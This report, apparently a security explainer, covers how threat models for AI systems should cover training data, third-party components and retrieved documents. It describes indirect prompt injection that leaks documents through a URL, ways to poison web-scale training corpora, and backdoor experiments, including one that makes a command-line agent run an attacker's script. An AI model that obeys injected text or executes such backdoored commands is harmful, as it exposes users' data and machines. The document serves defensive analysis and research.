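# What a threat model for an AI system must cover beyond the API: training data, third-party components and retrieved documents

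## What a threat model is and what it means for one to be complete

A threat model is a structured account of how someone could attack a system. It sets out the system's assets (whatever its builders want to protect), the attackers they have in mind, how those attackers could get in, the harm they could do, and the defences the builders plan. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define the activity as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. A representation is a drawing or description, and engineers do not analyse any part of the system that it leaves out.

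A threat model for an AI system has to cover more than the application programming interface (API), the channel through which a user or another program sends the model a request and receives an answer. Attackers have other ways in, though diagrams of AI systems often show only the API. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) names the training data, the training process and the validation process among the things an adversary can influence, and adds that an AI system's dependencies now sit on many separate infrastructures, often in the cloud. With so much to consider beyond the API, it is not obvious where the threat model can stop.

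### The four questions and the diagram

Much current practice follows four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) has a team ask what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about those problems and, at the end, whether it did a good job.

Shostack replaced "building" with "working on" because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product every time, including parts it finished long ago. He argues that each team deals best with threats to the part it is working on, and that ideally the teams then compare notes to find threats to the whole. The advice is sensible, but when a company downloads a model for an AI product, nobody there is working on the model, and the people who made it don't take part in the discussion. The model can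 therefore drop out of every team's scope without anyone deciding to leave it out.

Teams usually answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, uses five symbols: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, "interactors" (the people and outside systems at the edges) and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line across which data or code passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The designer controls the more trusted side but can assume nothing about the other side, where an attacker can bypass the official software and send anything.

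The team then checks each element of the diagram for threats. Hernan and colleagues use a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (doing something and later denying it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All six apply to processes, while tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. In their example, a fictional firm called Fabrikam collects sales files on a central server. The server side of the first diagram has two processes, two data stores and three data flows, which comes to 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 checks.

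That first diagram is incomplete because it shows data going into the analysis database but no one reading it. The customer who ordered the system never mentioned the readers, but they are in scope for security purposes, even if a designer might disagree. Hernan and colleagues make it a rule that every data store needs a reader or writer on the diagram, since data has to come from somewhere. Diagrams of AI systems tend to break this rule by leaving out the writers, showing a model and a document store but not who wrote what is in them.

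### A support assistant and the people who can write to it

A hypothetical retailer runs a support assistant on its website to answer questions that customers type in. If a question is about a parcel, the assistant can look up the order and send an email.

At its centre is a large language model, a program that generates text. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions come close to the desired ones. Training from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from somebody else's model, as Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains. The retailer did this too, downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The publisher had first pretrained the model to predict text, using a very large corpus, much of it from the public web. It had then post-trained the model to answer questions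 and follow instructions. The retailer then fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further, on several years of support tickets.

The website reaches the model through an open-source proxy, a program that forwards requests and holds the access keys. Before each request goes to the model, the system searches the company's internal wiki and customer email archive and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input, next to the customer's question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the store it searches is its knowledge base. The assistant is also an agent because other software carries out the model's output as actions (the order lookup, the email).

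An attacker studying this system will want to know how data they control can reach the model. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* lists this first among the attacker's questions. Defenders can ask the same question about each component.

| Component | What it does | Who outside the company can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window and API | Takes customers' questions | Any customer |
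| Downloaded model | Produces the answers | Its publisher, anyone whose web pages entered the pretraining corpus, anyone able to alter the files where they are hosted |
| Old support tickets | Fine-tuning data | Every customer who ever opened a ticket |
| Open-source proxy | Forwards requests to the model | Its maintainers, the maintainers of packages it depends on, anyone who steals their publishing credentials |
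| Internal wiki | Part of the knowledge base | Nobody directly, but employees paste in text from suppliers and customers |
| Customer emails | Part of the knowledge base | Anyone who knows the address |
| Order lookup | Fetches an order record | Customers, through the name, address and delivery-note fields |
| Mail sender | Sends messages | Nobody directly; it is a way out for data |
| Prompt assembly | Joins instructions, question and retrieved passages into one input | Nobody directly, but text from the chat, the wiki, the emails and the order records passes through it |

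### What a threat model limited to the API covers

If the retailer's security team draws only one trust boundary, between the customer and the API, it will think of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. It will also think of data extraction, where a customer coaxes out the assistant's hidden instructions or fragments of old tickets, or sends enough queries to train a copy of the model on the answers. The third threat it will think of is overuse, where someone floods the service until other customers can't reach it or the retailer faces a damaging computing bill.

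These are real threats, and there is a decent case for starting with them. An attacker at the API can try repeatedly with little effort and see each result at once. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) observes that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to an API. The research literature also seems to emphasize attacks through the interface, judging by a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025). Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources, drew 24 attack variants from them and matched each to the parts of a system it targets. Of the 28 entries in the resulting tables, 15 list the input interface.

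API attacks are also easy to test. Karagjaur drew 100 prompts at random from a public collection of jailbreaks, excluded 27 that relied on an accompanying image, and sent the rest to Mistral Small, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Of these 73 prompts, 57 led to harmful output. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen result, was therefore 78%. With Mistral's optional guardrail, which adds a request for safer behaviour before the prompt, the count fell to 51, or 70%. The first rate would have been 57% if the total had included the image prompts.

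The API-only threat model covers only one group of outsiders from the table's right-hand column, the customers typing into the chat window. It leaves out the same customers when they write tickets, emails and delivery notes, and everyone who contributed to the model or the proxy.

Some of the people the threat model left out can practise data poisoning, which means placing chosen content in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, where someone alters the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, where someone contaminates a source before the developer collects data from it. Marshall and colleagues give an example of indirect poisoning in which a company trains a model on oil futures prices scraped from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, and nothing looks wrong in the company's own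 systems. Poisoning the retailer's tickets is even easier, because the attacker only has to open some.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular text or pattern, called the trigger. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes such backdoors and notes that the trigger may help the attacker escape detection. Someone who tests the finished model through the API without knowing the trigger will mostly see ordinary answers.

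The knowledge base is open to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. NVIDIA gives a hypothetical example in which a RAG application collects comments from a public developer forum. The attacker writes a post containing an instruction in invisible characters, and an automatic process copies the post into the document store. When a different user later asks about the post's topic, the search retrieves the post and adds the hidden instruction to the model's input. The model follows the instruction and puts the internal documents from the same search into a web address. When the user's browser loads that address, it sends the documents to the attacker's server. The attacker has no access to the victim's session, and the attack keeps working for as long as the post stays in the store. Against the retailer,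 an email to the support address would work as well as a forum post.

Ordinary software can usually treat a customer's email as inert data, but a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and may act on either. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* identifies this difference as the root of the new attack surface (all the points at which someone outside the system's control can influence it). Microsoft therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary. For text that will reach a model, the retailer has to draw the trust boundary according to who wrote it. The email archive sits on the company's own server, behind its login, so a diagram based on network location would mark it as trusted even though strangers wrote the emails.

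As early as 2019, Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's engineers to assume that someone had compromised their training data and its provider, to include the training data stores in the threat model, and to list the open-source software and every third-party supplier of data or models.

### Three senses of "complete"

A team that has taken all this in will want to know when it has finished, and "complete" can mean at least three things.

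Completeness can mean that the threat model addresses every component and data flow of the system, which this report calls component completeness. A reviewer can check it by comparing the diagram with the running system's installed packages, network connections, search index sources and tool permissions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, where "complete" is a verb, gives a fair idea of what belongs on the diagram: how the system builds its prompts, its memory, its tools, the outside data it takes in, and the points where a human must approve. The check will miss any component that is missing from the inventory of the running system. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* warns that a team that fails to account for every part of a system risks deploying it with vulnerabilities.

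Catalogue completeness means that for every attack in some published list, such as those of NIST, MITRE and OWASP, the team has planned a defence or written down why the attack does not apply. A reviewer can check this too, by going down the list. A threat model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The retailer might list the wiki in its threat model and note that only employees can edit it, but never mention indirect prompt injection. Or the team might tick off "data poisoning" after screening the old tickets, without considering the corpus on which the downloaded weights were trained. Checking every pairing of component and attack, as STRIDE does on a small scale, catches both mistakes but takes much longer.

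A worried executive probably takes "complete" to mean route completeness, where the threat model covers every route that an attacker could find. A reviewer cannot confirm this, because nobody has a list of all possible routes to compare the threat model with. One successful attack by an unlisted route proves the threat model incomplete, but failed attacks don't settle the question, however many there are.

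Combinations of components make a complete threat model harder to achieve. The assistant's nine components form 36 pairs, and 502 groups of two or more. Hernan and colleagues concede that even when each component is immune to a threat by itself, they cannot show that the assembled system is, because joining systems tends to break the assumptions behind each one. The order lookup and the mail sender are each harmless enough alone, but if a model that can use both reads a stranger's email, the email could cause it to send customer records outside the company. A persistent team could work through all 502 groups, but the greater obstacle is that it would have to think of everything an attacker might do with each one, on a system that changes whenever someone updates a package or edits the wiki.

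Shostack is impatient with the pursuit of completeness. He writes that some practitioners worry so much about threats that appear only in combination that they take in ever larger views of the system, and their analysis gives the team less and less to act on. He has a point about effort, but the combined threats remain just as common. To handle threats the analysis misses, nccdavid suggests treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it any asset that an attacker should not have. If the assistant can look up only the orders of the customer it is talking to, an unforeseen route into the model exposes fewer records. Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage, and contrasts this with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that engineers can remove risks entirely. That contrast is overdrawn, since Hernan and colleagues, writing about ordinary software,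 told teams to continue until they were comfortable with the threats that remained.

### A completeness score of 0.93

Hernan and colleagues also wrote that no well-established measure of a threat model's quality existed. Karagjaur's thesis offers one. It divides a language-model system into seven "system assets": the input interface, the model, the hardware that runs it, the enabling software components, the supporting IT infrastructure, the processing system and the training system. Karagjaur then looked for each of them in the public code and documentation of Mistral Small, and gave 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Six assets scored 1 and the training system scored 0.5:

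completeness = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 7 = 6.5 / 7 ≈ 0.93

This is a kind of component completeness, and the arithmetic is right, but the seven assets are the thesis's own list, and small changes to the list change the score. The processing system consists of the hardware, the software components and the IT infrastructure, which are already listed separately. Without the processing system, the score is 5.5 / 6, or 0.92. If the training system is removed from the original seven instead, the score rises to 6 / 6, or 1.00, even though the threat model covers less.

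The fraction also cannot fall when the real system has a component that the list lacks, because Karagjaur started from the list and checked whether Mistral Small had a counterpart for each item. For example, the thesis reprints a few lines of Mistral's code to show that it has an input interface, and those lines include a field for the tools that the model may call, but tools are not one of the seven assets. Neither is a knowledge base, although stored text for retrieval is mentioned under IT infrastructure. The retailer could connect its assistant to the wiki, the email archive, the order system and the mail sender, and the score would still be 0.93.

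Karagjaur acknowledges that the same person wrote the threat model and did the scoring, that only one model was scored, and that a scale from 0 to 1 may oversimplify. The thesis gives Mistral's training system 0.5 because Karagjaur found the company's fine-tuning tools but no description of how it had trained the model. It then treats threats to the training system as inapplicable, even though the missing description shows only that Mistral had not published an account of the training. Because the thesis's tables list the training system as the only target of backdoor poisoning, this rule also removes backdoors from the analysis. A retailer that downloads the weights still gets the results of that training, including any backdoor.

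## How an outsider's text gets into a training corpus

An outsider can place text in a corpus like the one behind the retailer's downloaded model by posting it on the public web, without access to the publisher's computers. How much gets in depends on how the publisher collects and filters its data, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

### Expired domains

For years, research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways an outsider could do this.

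One attack targets large image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of these datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures. People training a model download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later, when some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain name and put a different picture at the old address. The attacker can't change the captions, so they have to pick addresses whose captions suit their purpose.

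Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that spending $60 a year on expired domains would typically give a buyer control of at least 0.01% of the images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains for each, logged the requests and answered every one with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

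Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes as a remedy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each image, anyone who downloads the images can recompute the hashes and discard images that no longer match. Six of the ten datasets then added standard SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that most users of these datasets use.

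| Dataset | Images (millions) | Share buyable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | at least 0.01% | Added afterwards |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | at least 0.02% | Added afterwards |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | at least 0.02% | Added afterwards |
| COYO-700M | 747 | at least 0.10% | Only a looser kind, which an attacker can fool |
| LAION-400M | 408 | at least 0.05% | Added afterwards |
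| Conceptual 12M | 12 | at least 0.12% | Added afterwards |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | at least 0.08% | Added afterwards |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | at least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | at least 0.61% | Already had them, but most download scripts ignore them |
| PubFig | 0.06 | at least 0.32% | Already had them, but most download scripts ignore them |

When a security conference accepted the paper for 2024, the programme committee complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted their findings.

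### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

An outsider can also get text into a training corpus by editing Wikipedia just before it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so developers train on the copies it publishes twice a month. Editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes, but a malicious edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in that copy permanently, even if it is later reverted on the site.

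An attacker can predict when a Wikipedia article will be copied. Wikipedia announces when each run starts, and the copying programs work through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The English edition takes nearly a day to copy, and an article that was copied nine hours into the last run will be copied about nine hours into the next one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copying, on average, and about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

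A malicious Wikipedia edit fails if it is made after the article is copied into the snapshot, or so early that an editor undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker who timed edits to balance these two risks, with one attempt per article, could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They made no edits to test this, and they concede that edit limits and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below that figure. However, an attacker targeting only a few articles could try again at every snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median across the editions was 8.2%.

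Wikipedia could copy articles into each snapshot in random order, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would protect 89.5% of them if the copying took 24 hours. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. This would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, but it would miss edits too subtle for them to notice. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

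### Comments across the open web

Wikipedia is a small target for an attacker because it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the openly published corpus behind the Olmo language models. About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases copies of some two billion web pages at a time. An attacker owns almost none of those pages but can leave comments on some of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus.

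The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release (CC-MAIN-2025-51) and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in their own copies of these pages with planted question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words each, and posted nothing on real websites. Then they ran the edited pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3.

Resiliparse, a program that reduces a web page to plain text, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rule-based filters, which check such things as length and repetition, passed 28.8% of the pages that remained. Of those, 40.4% passed the filters for English, and 47.1% of the rest passed a classifier that scores quality. Together the three filters let through 5.5%. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

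0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia. That comparison makes an attacker seem more capable than they are, because to reach 0.13% they would have to comment on every page with a comment section, or roughly 68 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If 0.13% of pages get through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 to get that many into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible for automated commenting. The 250 refers to documents already in the training data, although the trade site ExecutiveGov describes it as the number an attacker needs to post online.

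Even 190,000 may be too high, because most of those pages have no comment section and a bot can skip them. If we count only pages with comment sections, the attacker needs 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 pages.

In another respect the estimate is too generous, because the simulation replaced comments that websites had already published and so skipped the spam filters and moderators that a new comment has to get past. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment system, about 23%, let people post without an account. If websites blocked nine in ten planted comments, the attacker would need about 63,000 attempts instead of 6,300, which is still not many for a bot. A greater uncertainty is that Graf and colleagues tested one crawl and one set of filters, both public, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

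Advertisements turned out to be useless to the attacker, although anyone can buy space for them on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the same crawl but no text advertisements. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. A single threat-model entry for "third-party content on web pages" would combine a route that seems to work with one that doesn't.

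### The Pravda network

Some people want to influence future models this way. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to feed models corrupted material as a protest. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It published about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and has since reached as many as 23,000, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue count cited by Pulse Z. Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them.

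The network publishes so much text for so few readers that it is plausibly writing for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, coined the term "LLM (large language model) grooming" for this practice. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote cautiously of a "potential intent" to do this.

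An article from the network could reach a chatbot's answer through a live web search or through the model's training data, and most of the evidence concerns search. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's article quotes this wording, but its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to training data instead.

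The 33% figure is disputed. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed research note, reports an April 2025 test of four chatbots in which 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The note attributes them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except poor sources. It also criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

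The complaint about the counting is fair, but the argument from data voids doesn't rule out grooming. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to publish on topics nobody else covers, and the note itself acknowledges that someone may create data voids on purpose. The note also relies on 13 questions from a single day.

A newer test also suggests that the effect through search is modest. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how journalists and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did.

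None of these tests can show whether the network's articles entered anyone's training data, because a model's answers don't cite the text it was trained on. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for more direct evidence and found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). Even if all of them were in a single release of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

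DFRLab also tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model continued a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word, which is good evidence that some copy of the article was in the training data. The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The test was inconclusive for the Pravda network because most of its articles date from after December 2023, when the model's knowledge ends.

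DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. That seems right for RT, but only in the narrow sense that one article got in. The evidence so far on the Pravda network shows only that its pages were crawled, and the experiment with comments suggests that filters may discard most crawled pages. Still, 40,000 pages is far more than 250, so it would be rash to assume that none survived.

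### What the defences miss

Hashes work well for detecting images that have changed since the maintainer saw them, but the maintainer may have seen a poisoned version. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year. The maintainer therefore has to compute each hash when first collecting the image. For a planted comment or a well-timed Wikipedia edit, a hash only confirms that the poisoned text reached the developer unchanged. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

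Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, and a strict check rejects these along with the poisoned ones. LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional for this reason.

A developer can also choose its sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde removed websites on blocklists of domains linked to propaganda, but still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left. So it sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. This topic filter must have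 removed a good deal of honest writing on those subjects, and it wasn't applied to the other languages, although the Pravda network also publishes in English.

Blocking a domain does not exclude material that appears on a reputable one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to posts. A planted comment is even harder to block by domain because it appears on an unrelated site, such as a travel blog.

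Deduplication removes repeated text, so it would reduce a text like the RT article, which Common Crawl archived at least 17 times in 2023, to one copy. The version that Graf and colleagues tested compares whole documents, so it would miss the same comment posted under a thousand different articles. Tilde compared text by line and by paragraph, which should catch a pasted comment, but it had too much English text to run the paragraph check on it. An attacker can also avoid repetition by having a language model write a new comment each time.

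Quality filters score the whole page, and they measure something closer to style than to truth. In one of Graf and colleagues' trials, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a score far above the threshold. However, an attacker gains little by polishing the text. When the researchers had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly.

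Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, mainly to improve the data. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting destroys most artificial strings. The trigger they planted survived in 6.7% of documents, while plain false claims such as "this brand is better than that one" survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore gives some protection against backdoors that depend on an odd trigger, but much less against propaganda.

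Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, and flag pages where new comments appear between one crawl and the next. They haven't tested either idea. Stripping comments would block the route they describe, but it would also remove some useful discussion. It would not affect the Pravda network, whose articles are the main text of its own pages.

Only whoever assembles the corpus can apply these defences. A company whose chatbot searches the web can block a harmful domain as soon as it learns of it, but the retailer can't remove an article from weights it has already downloaded. If the publisher hasn't described its corpus and filters, the retailer can't tell which of the routes were open, so its threat model should list the pretraining data as an unchecked source.

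## Experiments that plant a backdoor through training data

An attacker who can add text to a training corpus must add enough to change the model. Researchers measure how much is enough by poisoning a corpus and training a model on it from scratch. For years they assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and most attackers could not supply 0.1% of a very large corpus.

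### 250 documents of gibberish

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount for their size, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

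Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every size of model, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

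The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model is normally trained on. That share is about 22 times as large as in the larger model's training data, but the backdoor worked no better.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it shows up in a model that has only been through pretraining, but most attackers would want a different behavior. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team also tested a subtler backdoor, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose partly trained versions are public. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples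 the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% of the data or 5%.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but to comply when the trigger followed the request. They then fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is best read as a summary of their runs.

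Thirty-odd examples is very few compared with the retailer's several years of support tickets. The attacker in this experiment wrote both the requests and the replies, but a customer who opens a ticket writes only the requests. To plant the same backdoor in the support assistant, an attacker would have to get the retailer's own staff to send suitable replies or change the stored tickets.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

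Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training. In a small trial, they trained their poisoned Pythia model on examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%.

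*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also gives some grounds for optimism, because a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, at a poison rate of 0.5%, stopped working after direct preference optimization (DPO) on clean data. Both are common stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers, and in DPO it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

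In these experiments, the clean training targeted the same behaviour that the backdoor altered. The Pythia model was trained to answer in English, and the DPO data favoured harmless answers, while the backdoor undermined refusals. An attacker would do better to choose a behaviour that ordinary post-training does not cover.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the command line, where a user controls a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the model write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can change that script at any time, the model only has to memorise one command for the attacker to be able to do almost anything on the user's machine.

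Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of it, and knows nothing about the rest of the training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, with the poisoned documents mixed in.

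All the post-training data was clean. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers. Next came DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, where the model received a reward if its command completed the task.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the poisoned documents. They gave it 10,000 technical topics and a range of styles, such as forum answers and manual pages, to keep the documents varied. They compared two kinds of poison.

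A demonstration is an invented conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Models read conversations in a fixed layout, which a small program called a chat template sets. An outside attacker doesn't know which template the developer will use, so the researchers spread the demonstrations over 32 public templates and left out the one their agent would use.

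A statement of the rule contains no conversation. It could be a note about a routine software fix that mentions in passing that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The model reads that the rule exists but never sees an assistant obey it.

The triggers also came in two kinds. The rare trigger was a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to get it in front of the agent later, for example on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. An employee of that company could set it off by asking for help with their own files, and the attacker would not have to do anything after the poisoning.

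### Success rates after the last stage

Hu and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 prompts containing its trigger, and had it answer each prompt 32 times. For their main result, they count a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contains the command. The table gives the results for stated rules at a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

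| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 answers | Share of single answers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
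| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

The two columns differ so much because 32 attempts give the attacker many chances. If a single answer to a prompt contains the command with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 answers is

1 − (1 − p)^32

The chance of at least one success is 48% for a p of 2% and 97% for a p of 10%. The formula applies to individual prompts, not to the averages in the table. With the rare trigger and the largest model, the average p was 1.8%. If every prompt had that same p, 44% of the prompts would have had a success, but only 10.5% did. The successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts, where roughly one answer in six contained the command.

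Hu and colleagues defend the 32-answer figure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user is affected. A company estimating the risk of a single request should look at the single-answer column. There the ordinary trigger is still alarming, at about half of all answers from the largest model, but the rare trigger looks much weaker.

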